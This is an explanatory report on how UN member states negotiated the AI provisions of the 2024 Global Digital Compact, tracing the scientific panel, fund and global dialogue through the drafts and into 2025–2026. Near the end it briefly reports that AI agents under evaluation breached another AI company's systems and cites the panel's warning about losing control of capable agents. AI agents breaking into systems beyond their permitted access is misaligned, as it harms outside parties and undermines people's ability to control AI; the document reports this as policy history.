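# Negotiating the AI provisions of the UN Global Digital Compact (2024)

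## How the Compact was negotiated and what each side wanted

The Global Digital Compact ("the Compact") is an agreement among United Nations member states on how they will cooperate over digital technology. They adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future (General Assembly resolution 79/1). Four of the Compact's five objectives concern the digital divide, the digital economy, safety and rights online, and data. The fifth concerns artificial intelligence, and commits states to set up an international scientific panel on AI and begin a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. The adopted text, the United Nations' *Annex I*, limits states' commitments to "the non-military domain".

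The Compact is not legally binding. It is not a treaty, so no state signed or ratified it, and no court can enforce it. Outside a few matters such as the UN's own budget, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to governments. In the zero draft, the first text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the ambassadors who drafted it invited governments to "report voluntarily" on their progress through a web portal, and companies and civil society groups to endorse the document if they wished. Critics in Russia later listed the "lack of binding legal force" among the Compact's faults, according to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, which administers Russia's national internet domains.

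The General Assembly can create UN bodies, set their rules and assign work to the Secretary-General. It can therefore set up an AI panel by its own decision, while a promise to govern AI in the public interest depends on each government's goodwill. This helps to explain why so much of the argument in 2024 was about institutions.

### From "Our Common Agenda" to a first draft

The idea for the Compact came from the UN's leadership. In 2020, the UN's 75th anniversary, member states made twelve pledges, one of them to "improve digital cooperation". Secretary-General António Guterres responded the following year with a report, "Our Common Agenda", in which he proposed that states agree a digital compact at a future summit. According to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, which gives this history, the text would join the Pact for the Future only "if intergovernmentally agreed",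 so the negotiations could have failed.

AI was a small part of the plan at first. In 2021 Guterres listed its regulation as one of several possible topics, along with connecting people without internet access and giving people choices about their data. The timeline in *Global Digital Compact*, a page from the internet policy observatory Digital Watch, shows that preparations moved slowly. Rwanda and Sweden took charge of the process in October 2022 and held eight thematic sessions in the spring of 2023, one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. Guterres published a policy brief that May, and Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023.

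By February 2024 the organisers had an outline, but its AI section was a placeholder "pending ongoing discussions". The G77 and China, a negotiating bloc of China and more than 130 developing countries, wanted to know why. A Ugandan diplomat speaking for the bloc insisted in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) that a separate General Assembly resolution on AI, then under negotiation, should not pre-empt the Compact. Five weeks later, nine paragraphs had replaced the placeholder.

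### How states make such a text

Two ambassadors, Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden, ran the talks as co-facilitators and wrote each draft. Delegations went through each draft section by section in meetings called readings, and proposed changes aloud and in writing. The co-facilitators then chose which changes to include in the next version.

This gives the drafters a good deal of influence. Lynch (2024), a reporter for the development news site Devex, described a 76-page compilation of governments' amendments to the first draft in *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*. The revision that followed was 13 pages long and left out many of China's proposals, though Lynch expected them to return. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) on that revision, the G77 praised the cut in length and said that the substance had hardly changed,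 but reserved the right to look more closely.

The need for consensus limits the drafters' influence. The aim is to adopt the text without a vote, which means that no state objects strongly enough to stop it. This is weaker than unanimity, because a government can let a text through and then declare that it does not consider itself part of the agreement. According to the think tank CEPA, Russia and Argentina did this with the Compact.

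Co-facilitators use a silence procedure to test for consensus. They circulate a text they believe every state can accept and set a deadline. If no state objects in writing by then, the text counts as agreed. Diplomats call an objection "breaking the silence". The procedure puts the burden on the objector, since a delegation with a modest grievance must decide whether to reopen the whole package. In 2024, states broke the silence in July and again in August.

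Companies, engineers and campaign groups mostly followed the negotiations from outside. In their cover letter to the zero draft, Milambo and Eneström (2024) promised these groups periodic briefings, the first to be held online on 24 April, and scheduled the first reading for 12 April. The G77 asked for a postponement so that delegations could consult their capitals, and the reading took place on 2 and 3 May (IISD, 2024).

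| Date (2024) | Text | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Zero draft | Presentation on 5 April, first reading on 2–3 May |
| 15 May | Rev 1 | Presentation on 16 May, section-by-section reading on 6–7 June, further meetings scheduled for 20–21 June |
| 26 June | Rev 2 | 3 July held in reserve for more consultations |
| 11 July | Rev 3 | Several governments rejected it |
| Late August | Rev 4 | Last numbered draft |
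| 22 September | The Compact | Adoption as an annex to the Pact for the Future |

In a June letter that Lucien (2024) forwarded to an internet-governance mailing list, the co-facilitators said they hoped to reach consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's July meeting on its development goals. They missed that target by about two months. The Compact was adopted by consensus, as the technology trade association CCIA (2024) noted the same day.

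### The Advisory Body

While states negotiated, a group of experts worked on the same subject. Guterres had appointed this group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI ("the Advisory Body"), in October 2023. Its 39 members included his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat. Its interim report, "Governing AI for Humanity", argued for a central UN role.

On 25 March 2024, one week before the zero draft came out, the Advisory Body briefed member states. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes the presentation, based on a copy. The experts wanted a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of new risks, a high-level group that would meet once a year, and a forum outside the UN to align technical standards. They also wanted a partnership to help poorer countries build skills, a global fund starting with $10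 billion, and a "small, agile" AI office in the UN Secretariat. They thought it was too early for an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres had suggested in 2023.

Much of this reappeared in the zero draft, including the panel with its six-monthly reports, the yearly meeting, and the fund at a hundredth of the size. The overlap helped the co-facilitators, who could point to expert advice. It also caused trouble, because the Advisory Body's final report was not due until that summer, and states would have to settle the wording on AI before they had read it or soon after it came out. The members understood the timing, and in July a draft summary of the report reached key players in the talks. *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) quotes one observer as saying that Gill had released it "in an effort to influence the GDC negotiations".

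### Two General Assembly resolutions

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, each brought a resolution to the General Assembly while the Compact was being negotiated. The US resolution came first. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/265 by consensus on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors and China's support. It calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems that serve the UN's development goals and respect human rights. It creates no new institution, and the United States wanted to keep it that way. In a confidential paper to other governments the following month, the United States wrote that nobody should read the resolution as "identifying gaps and calling for new functions".

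China's resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, met more resistance. The draft that China circulated in May, which Lynch reviewed, did not mention human rights. It applied the principles of sovereign equality and non-interference to AI and asked the UN to play a central role in a framework for AI capacity-building. It also condemned "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority, which would include the American ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. American and European diplomats called the draft unbalanced, and the United States added that it would oppose any wording that challenged its right to impose sanctions.

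To win American support, China made concessions on all three points. Lynch reported that it emphasized the promotion of human rights, removed the passages against sanctions, and amended the provision on the UN's central role. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 by consensus in early July, with more than 140 sponsors. China then issued an action plan on AI capacity-building and, with Zambia, set up a "Group of Friends" on the same subject. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes both as efforts to implement the resolution and the Compact.

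Other delegations found the competition tiresome, and many told Lynch that the two powers were trying to prejudge the wider talks. They had a point, but the July bargain also showed that China would accept human rights language in a UN text on AI, and that the United States would join a Chinese initiative once the claims about sanctions and UN centrality were removed or softened.

### The opening positions of 5 April 2024

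Milambo and Eneström presented the zero draft to member states on 5 April. The draft recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting international AI governance" and proposed six new arrangements: a scientific panel, an annual global dialogue, an AI fund, a Secretariat office for digital technology, an advisory service on human rights, and a high-level review every two years.

The fullest record of the meeting is Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a software-generated transcript of the recording. It contains errors, including one that makes a warning from the G77 and China about new bodies read as an endorsement. In the transcript, the group's speaker says that proposals for new bodies "should already be discussed or considered" if they fill gaps, but the text the G77 published has "only" instead of "already".

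The bloc wanted a leading role for the UN in AI governance, equal participation by all countries, and more technology transfer to developing countries. It called the zero draft's proposals on AI "a good basis", but objected to phrases such as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", which limited the promises on technology transfer. China went further in its national statement, saying that the UN should be "the main channel" for global AI governance, in a process that is driven by member states and respects national sovereignty. Four days later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English account (2024), Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu used the slightly softer phrase "a main channel" with Gill.

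The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia argued for multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society help make the rules alongside governments. Their usual models were the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that dates from 2003, and the Internet Governance Forum, an open forum for discussion with no decision-making power. Under the opposite model, UN-centred governance, governments make the rules in bodies where every state has a seat. Lynch described the talks as a contest between these two visions, with the United States and its allies on one side and China and other authoritarian-minded governments on the other.

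Russia was closer to the second camp, though it did not speak that day. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, later argued that the UN, as an intergovernmental organisation, was the right place to develop fair rules for AI. Russia nevertheless refused to support the Compact.

Lynch's division works well for the question of who leads. It works badly for the question of whether to build anything new, because there the doubts ran through every group. Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024), a newsletter on UN affairs, attributed the worry about duplication to "some Global North" states. The transcript shows it spread much wider:

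- The G77 and China would consider new bodies only where they filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements. China repeated the point about duplication in its own name.
- Australia used almost the same test, and so did Costa Rica, a developing country that liked the proposals.
- Vietnam, speaking after the G77 and the Southeast Asian group had spoken for it, wanted a closer look at whether each new follow-up mechanism was necessary and feasible.
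- Japan wanted first to match the Compact's commitments to the mandates of existing institutions, and to hear from the UN agencies concerned.
- Switzerland asked for an "in-depth gap analysis" before any decision on how to carry out the functions that the Advisory Body had identified.

This was partly because the UN was short of cash in 2024. Fifty-one member states had not paid their full share of the regular budget the year before, and the Secretariat had restricted hiring. Both the G77 and Japan mentioned the shortage. UN agencies were reluctant for their own reasons. Diplomats told Lynch that the International Telecommunication Union, which runs an annual AI forum, and UNESCO, which had written guidelines on AI ethics, felt they were already doing what Gill proposed.

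Switzerland also argued that adding bodies could be unfair, because countries with small delegations cannot staff every meeting and could end up shut out of a system meant to include everyone. The 55 small states for which Singapore spoke did not seem to share that fear. Singapore urged the co-facilitators to make the draft even more ambitious. On AI, it supported their approach of building on the Advisory Body's work and asked them to leave the wording open until the experts had finished. It agreed, however, that new arrangements should draw on existing structures and avoid duplication.

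Some governments that were cautious about the proposals also pointed to the unfinished report. Canada, "deeply concerned with the scope and scale of new institutions, bodies, and funds", did not want to pre-empt the experts. The EU asked how the draft related to their final report and what value the proposals would add at UN level. It also wanted the text to commit to a "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based approach". It suggested that other forums, such as the Global Partnership on AI, might be better equipped for some of the work, but looked forward to discussing the scientific panel. The United Kingdom was less receptive, saying that the panel and the annual dialogue were both permanent structures that needed more detail and discussion first.

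India took note of the panel, the coordinating office and the funding mechanism without supporting or opposing them. It instead criticized the section on data, which it thought neglected data sovereignty. Costa Rica welcomed the panel, the dialogue and the fund, but asked where anyone would make the decisions that the panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform. It saw "a vacuum" there and wanted a dedicated body to fill it. The Democratic Republic of Congo, speaking for the French-speaking countries, proposed an addition that was not about AI, a global fund against digital illiteracy.

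The United States was at the other end of the debate. Its spoken remarks were friendly, calling the draft impressive and asking that any recommendations for UN governance of AI be "backed by rigorous analysis" and stay within the mandates of existing UN bodies. It was blunter in the confidential document that Lynch reported on 25 April, a week before the first reading began. There it wrote that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature", and it declined to accept that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI. It argued that a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions and so do more harm than good. It preferred that existing agencies take up AI within their own fields, with the Food and Agriculture Organization looking at food security and the World Meteorological Organization at weather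 forecasting.

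## The scientific panel and the AI fund

In its confidential paper of April 2024, the United States opposed both a scientific panel and an AI fund. The co-facilitators kept the panel in every later draft, though with fewer duties, and in July they replaced the fund with a request for financing ideas.

| Text (2024) | The panel's task | Reports | AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Assess risks and opportunities; support common definitions and assessment methods | Every six months, with early warning "as necessary" | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
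| Rev 1, 15 May | The same, for AI "and Emerging Technologies", plus work on mitigation measures | Required, at no set interval | Initial amount of $100 million |
| Rev 2, 26 June | AI only; assess impacts and risks, identify knowledge gaps; balanced geographic representation | Every year | A fund with no figure |
| Rev 3, 11 July | "Within the United Nations"; promote scientific understanding | No duty to report | No fund, only "financing options" |
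| The Compact, 22 September | As in Rev 3, with "Independent" in the panel's name | No duty to report | Financing options that take into account the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund |

### What the changes meant for the panel

Under the United Nations zero draft, the panel would have had to report every six months, so nobody could have held back bad news for long. It could also have given early warning, which implies a right to raise an alarm without waiting for a request or the next report. The panel would also have worked on common definitions and assessment methods. Laws apply only to what their definitions cover, so experts who settle what counts as an AI system, or how to test one, influence which products governments regulate.

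The United Nations text of Rev 1 drops the early warning and the six-month interval. The panel still had to "issue reports", but years could have passed between them without breaching any commitment. Its subject grew to include "emerging technologies", a loosely defined category so broad that the panel could easily have avoided the most contentious questions about AI. Rev 1 went further than the zero draft on one point, by having the panel contribute to "mitigation measures", which comes close to advising governments on what to do.

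The co-facilitators reversed part of this in Rev 2, dated 26 June. It confines the panel to AI and requires a report every year, so a missing report would at least be obvious. It also replaces the panel's work on definitions and mitigation with the milder task of identifying "knowledge gaps". A new requirement of "balanced geographic representation" could strengthen the panel's warnings, since governments cannot easily dismiss experts from every region as the voice of a few rich countries, but it could weaken them if governments come to treat the seats as regional entitlements.

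Elsewhere in the AI section of Rev 2, "scientific consensus" became "scientific understanding". A body that promotes understanding can describe a disagreement without resolving it, so it isn't limited to publishing what its most reluctant member accepts. Whoever proposed it, the new wording partly addressed the American worry that a panel would fail to reach consensus.

The UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) contains no duty to report. It places the panel "within the United Nations" and no longer under its "auspices", which probably brought the panel closer to the governments that control the UN's rules and budget. Those governments would also set the panel's rules through an "intergovernmental process". But the draft calls the panel itself "independent", a word that earlier drafts had applied to its assessments.

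The final United Nations text keeps all of this and moves "Independent" into the panel's name. Any delegate who later wanted governments to approve the panel's findings would have to explain how that fitted the name, though the name itself does not protect the panel from political pressure.

The drafts alone don't show which government asked for which change. A diplomatic source told Lynch in July that delegations were still fighting hard over the panel, although they had agreed in principle to have one.

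### From a fund to "financing options"

The fund in the zero draft would have helped pay for data sets, computing power and training, and would have promoted AI applications that serve the UN's development goals. Guterres was to establish it under his authority and seek voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. Rev 1 kept the $100 million. Rev 2 still required Guterres to establish a fund, but dropped the amount, the launch date and the words "under his authority".

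By Rev 3 the fund was gone too. States would "invite" Guterres to develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider. The final text is somewhat stronger. It requests the options rather than inviting Guterres to develop them, and he has to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a "Global Fund on AI". Supporters of the fund got it back into the text this way, as an idea to consider. The options must be voluntary and complement existing UN funding mechanisms, so rich countries would not be obliged to pay and the new financing would not compete with existing UN funds.

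By then, according to Lynch, the Advisory Body had cut its proposed start-up fund from $1 billion to $100 million, the amount in the zero draft. Lynch had earlier put the original proposal at $10 billion and does not explain the difference in either account.

### Arguments about cost and duplication

In its paper, the United States objected to creating anything new before there was "fulsome consensus on where there may be gaps" in what existing UN agencies could do. This condition was hard to meet, because one doubtful government could always deny that such a consensus existed. The United States also feared a bureaucracy that would duplicate existing work.

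Distrust of the UN's leadership made things worse. One observer told Lynch that the concern was "mission creep", and that people suspected Guterres of seeking a legacy and Gill of seeking a job. Such gossip has little bearing on the merits of a panel. The sceptics had a better point about authority, since member states had never explicitly asked Guterres to build a system for governing AI or agreed to pay for one.

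In its draft final report, the Advisory Body replied that the world had a "global governance deficit" on AI. It also argued that, in fairness, a technology that affects everyone should not be governed only by those who now control it. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) quotes the Advisory Body's aim for the fund of putting "a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every region should have enough capacity to adapt AI models to local needs and join international work on them. Among developing countries, Costa Rica had already welcomed both the panel and the fund.

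The charge of duplication seems weaker against the panel than against the fund. Neither the International Telecommunication Union's forum nor UNESCO's guidelines was a regular scientific assessment. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, told Lynch that a UN clearing house for AI science was "not a terrible idea". He worried more that politics at UN headquarters would spread into technical decisions. The fund, by contrast, would have competed for donors with development banks and UN funds that already paid for digital projects.

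### The 2025 talks

The Compact left the panel's membership, reporting duties and relations with governments to a second negotiation, which Costa Rica and Spain led. It began on 17 January 2025 and produced five drafts by 17 July, according to the timeline on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

The main difficulty was deciding how closely to involve governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, had described the trade-offs the previous August. Broad participation wins political support but slows the work. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the unpublished information that AI companies hold about their newest systems. Carnegie suggested that the UN concentrate on periodic reports with deep involvement from member states, as in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and that other efforts complement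 these reports.

Costa Rica and Spain first proposed a two-tier panel. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by the civil society digital policy project CADE, says the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts to oversee all the panel's output. The General Assembly would elect a second committee of 40 to contribute to that output.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, would have given governments more say over the text. It proposed a council of 40 states that would approve the experts and the annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and a two-thirds majority, or 27 states, could rewrite the experts' wording and so remove a finding they disliked. Morse and colleagues accepted this because they expected governments to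 make more use of a report they had endorsed, and because they thought the IPCC's approval by consensus would be too slow for a yearly report. To protect the science, they would have barred people with direct ties to industry or government from the expert committee.

In May 2025 the co-facilitators proposed a compromise. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, they merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly. The Plenary would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel "input". It would also elect half of the 20-member committee that would choose the panel, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

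*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is an inside account of the dispute by Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, to offer administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, and they also wanted to keep UN officials out of its scientific work.

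### Resolution 79/325

The General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, without a vote, according to its record. The United States did not force a vote on the panel, although it was evidently willing to object in public that day. At the same meeting, according to the UN press office, it cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

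Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the scientific panel, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Up to twice a year, the panel's co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views. The document contains no Plenary on AI and no procedure for governments to approve or amend the panel's reports.

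The panel reports half as often as the 2024 zero draft proposed and lacks that draft's explicit task of developing common definitions. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a policy's likely effects but may not tell governments to adopt it. The members review existing research and have no mandate to carry out their own. But they can issue thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary, which gives them something close to the early-warning role that Rev 1 removed.

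The resolution has two weaknesses. It requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but does not exclude AI company employees, and Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. It is also vague about procedure. Governments set the rules for reviewing drafts and settling disagreements in the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but they could not agree on such rules for the AI panel, so its leaders had to write them. Oweke calls the vagueness a matter of "political expediency", though it also gave the experts more freedom.

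Funding could limit that freedom. The panel must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, notes that members are unpaid and that reports are expensive to produce. Experts in poorer countries may have the least time to spare, which would undermine the geographic balance that states asked for. When the Assembly reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, it may also decide whether to continue the panel. The first members will still be in office then and will know that governments can end their work.

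### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres announced the selection on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the selection included two nominees from the United States.

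Eight days later, the United States requested a recorded vote on the list. According to the UN meeting summary, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

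By then the United States had changed its argument. In 2024 it had called new bodies premature, which meant it could still agree to them later. Its representative now called the panel and the global dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection was to what its reports might lead to.

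Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

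### The first reports

The panel chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as its co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment.

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its members also say that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Bengio went further in a statement carried by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress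 may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) led with that danger and the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, also thought the report too cautious, but in how it defined AI. The definition builds on those of the OECD and the European Union but leaves the people who design and train the systems further in the background. Salvaggio argued that this attempt at neutrality was itself political, because governments that borrow the definition may lose sight of who is responsible for harm. The report does trace harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, in a passage Salvaggio praised, so the fault may lie more in the definition than in the analysis. States had dropped work on definitions from the panel's tasks in 2024, but its members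 could hardly write about AI without defining it.

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. It adds that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes, but this one appeared within months of the incident.

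The panel may not prescribe what governments should do about such warnings, but Guterres can. On 23 November he called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

### What became of the fund

UN Secretary-General António Guterres delivered the financing options in a report dated 2 July 2025. He sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and little computing power to those that build their own advanced models. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

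The report argues that countries in the two lowest tiers need outside help to build a basic level of capacity, because investors there often cannot expect a return high enough to justify the risk. Guterres suggested that these countries start with a little local computing power and rent the rest through cloud services, funded by taxes, philanthropy or aid. The Compact seeks funding "particularly" from the private sector and philanthropy, which is a difficulty because private investors have the least reason to invest where the need is greatest.

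The Compact required Guterres to submit options but did not require the General Assembly to choose one. *Objective 5.9*, a page on the UN's progress tracker, marks the first milestone as completed because the report exists. Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted eight weeks after the report's date, created no fund. It encouraged UN agencies to use their existing resources to help countries build AI capacity.

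## The global dialogue and the role of the UN

In April 2024, Costa Rica asked where governments would decide how to respond to the panel's findings. The Compact's closest answer is the global dialogue, a recurring meeting with no decision-making power. The co-facilitators changed the dialogue's membership in almost every draft and repeatedly reworded the description of the UN's role.

| Text (2024) | Who takes part in the dialogue | How often | The UN's role in AI governance |
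|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Outside experts and government AI safety institutes | Every year | "Central" in supporting it |
| Rev 1, 15 May | Government officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Every year | "Vital" in supporting and facilitating it |
| Rev 2, 26 June | Member states, with "inputs" from others | Every year | "Critical" in enabling and supporting it |
| Rev 3, 11 July | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | No set interval | "Important" in shaping, enabling and supporting it |
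| The Compact, 22 September | As in Rev 3 | No set interval | As in Rev 3 |

### Who would take part

The United Nations zero draft proposed a meeting of specialists, where experts from companies, universities, civil society and the technical community would have met staff from "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Safety institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The United Kingdom and the United States had announced the first two only in November 2023, so most governments had no obvious office to send staff from.

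In Rev 1, the co-facilitators proposed an "International Contact Group on AI Governance" for officials who work on AI safety and governance. It no longer included people from outside government. Companies and academics would have supported it from outside, for example at AI for Good, the annual summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In diplomacy, a contact group is usually a small set of governments that deals with a particular crisis, so the name was awkward in a text that promised "the full and equal participation of all countries". Rev 1 did not specify how many states would belong.

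Rev 2 of the United Nations text removed that doubt by turning the contact group back into a dialogue, this time among member states. Governments no longer had to send experts, so they could have sent their usual diplomats.

Two weeks later, Rev 3 restored companies, academics and campaign groups to the dialogue with the phrase "involving governments and all relevant stakeholders", but dropped the word "annual". It also changed "could" to "will" in the provision for holding the dialogue in the margins of other UN meetings. This partly addressed the complaints about cost and duplication, since the UN would not have to organise a separate conference, but it made the dialogue's timing depend on when other bodies met.

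The dialogue's link to the scientific panel weakened at the same time. In Rev 2, the panel's reports "would" inform the dialogue, and in Rev 3 its work "could" do so. The dialogue clause in the final text does not mention the panel. Governments could therefore leave a report they found inconvenient out of the dialogue and still keep their commitment.

The G77 seems to have missed the changes or chosen to overlook them. In its statement on the adopted texts, it welcomed an "Annual Global Dialogue" under "the auspices of the UN". Both phrases come from Rev 2, and neither is in the adopted clause.

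### From safety standards to best practices

Under the zero draft, participants in the dialogue would have worked to make countries' AI risk management and safety frameworks compatible. They would also have promoted safety standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits", which most UN members had not attended. The United Kingdom began that series at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

Rev 1 removed the references to the summits and the institutes, though safety remained the contact group's main focus. Rev 2 removed the word "safety" from the dialogue clause. A separate commitment to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" remained until Rev 3, when the co-facilitators replaced it with "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding".

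The difference between a safety standard and a best practice matters because a product can fail a standard. If governments agreed, for instance, that developers must test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, an untested model would clearly fail. If the same test were presented as a best practice, a government could choose to do nothing about it.

Some of the safety content survived elsewhere in the Compact. It promises "robust human oversight", which first appeared in Rev 2. It also calls on standards organisations to develop AI standards that "uphold safety", so the work on standards stayed with bodies mostly outside the UN. The drafts do not show who wanted this, but governments that feared duplication had a reason to, as did those more interested in getting access to AI than in restraining it.

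### From "central" to "important"

The adjective for the UN's role changed three times, and two of those changes mattered. The change between "vital" and "critical" made little difference, because the words mean nearly the same thing. A "central" role implies that other organisations arrange their work around the UN, while an "important" one leaves room for others that are just as important, such as the G7 or the OECD.

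Diplomats spend hours on such words because they expect them to reappear in later texts. Once states have adopted a phrase by consensus, it becomes "agreed language", and governments that accepted it find it harder to object when it is used again. For example, the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary from a non-profit that promotes an open internet, recommends keeping a paragraph on internet governance partly because its wording matches a text that the General Assembly had agreed in an earlier review. A phrase about the UN's role can also help a Secretary-General seeking staff and money for a new office. These uses help explain why the United States cared about the words "central role" in China's AI resolution.

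Supporters of a strong UN lost the adjective they wanted, but the verbs describing the UN's role became stronger. The zero draft described the UN only as "supporting" AI governance. From Rev 3, the text also described it as "shaping" that governance, which suggests a say in the content of the rules. This verb may prove more useful to them than the adjective, although Rev 3 also kept the statement that AI needs a "multistakeholder approach".

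### The internet dispute and the AI dispute

The most heated argument over the UN's role in 2024 was about internet governance. In June, China and the G77 proposed amendments that would have given governments at the UN a "leading role" in it. Lynch, who saw a copy, reported that the amendments would also have downgraded the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, where engineers and civil society have a voice.

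The amendments helped to provoke *An Open Letter to the United Nations*, dated 1 July 2024. Its 37 signatories included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's founders, and Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web. They argued that the internet has no centre of control because it consists of separate networks that each take part for their own reasons. Voluntary standards bodies, open to anyone, have kept these networks working together for decades. The signatories said that imposing a hierarchy on technical matters would erode this design, and they feared that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". They accepted that governments have to deal with online abuses. They also complained that engineers had only weak ways to take part in the talks.

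The letter does not mention AI, and its main argument does not easily apply to it. The internet only functions if independent networks cooperate, whereas one company can train and sell an advanced AI model by itself. AI also had no long-established system of open governance for the UN to disturb. The Internet Society's commentary objects to a new UN office for digital technology and to most of the Compact's follow-up procedures. Its only detailed proposal on AI is to mention work by companies, academics and civil society, and it suggests no change to the dialogue clause.

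One of the signatories, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did extend the argument to AI, telling Lynch that centralization is "a recipe for disaster" in complex systems "like the internet and AI". *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* (Komaitis, 2024) gives practical reasons for distrust. Speakers from outside government got two minutes each in the consultations, and the co-facilitators once ended a session while people were still waiting to talk. Komaitis adds that civil society has much less access to diplomats at UN headquarters in New York than in Geneva. These points apply to AI as much as to the internet. The essay is less reliable on the new UN office, which Komaitis describes as unaccountable to member states. The Compact only asks the Secretary-General to consult member states and submit a proposal for the office, including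 its staffing and budget, to the General Assembly.

David Kaye saw little harm in a UN clearing house for AI science, but he feared for the technical rules that let networks communicate across borders. He did not think the UN's technology envoy wanted to undo those rules. He worried that "the more you put this into the U.N.", the more states would dominate, including China and Russia, which can block traffic at their borders.

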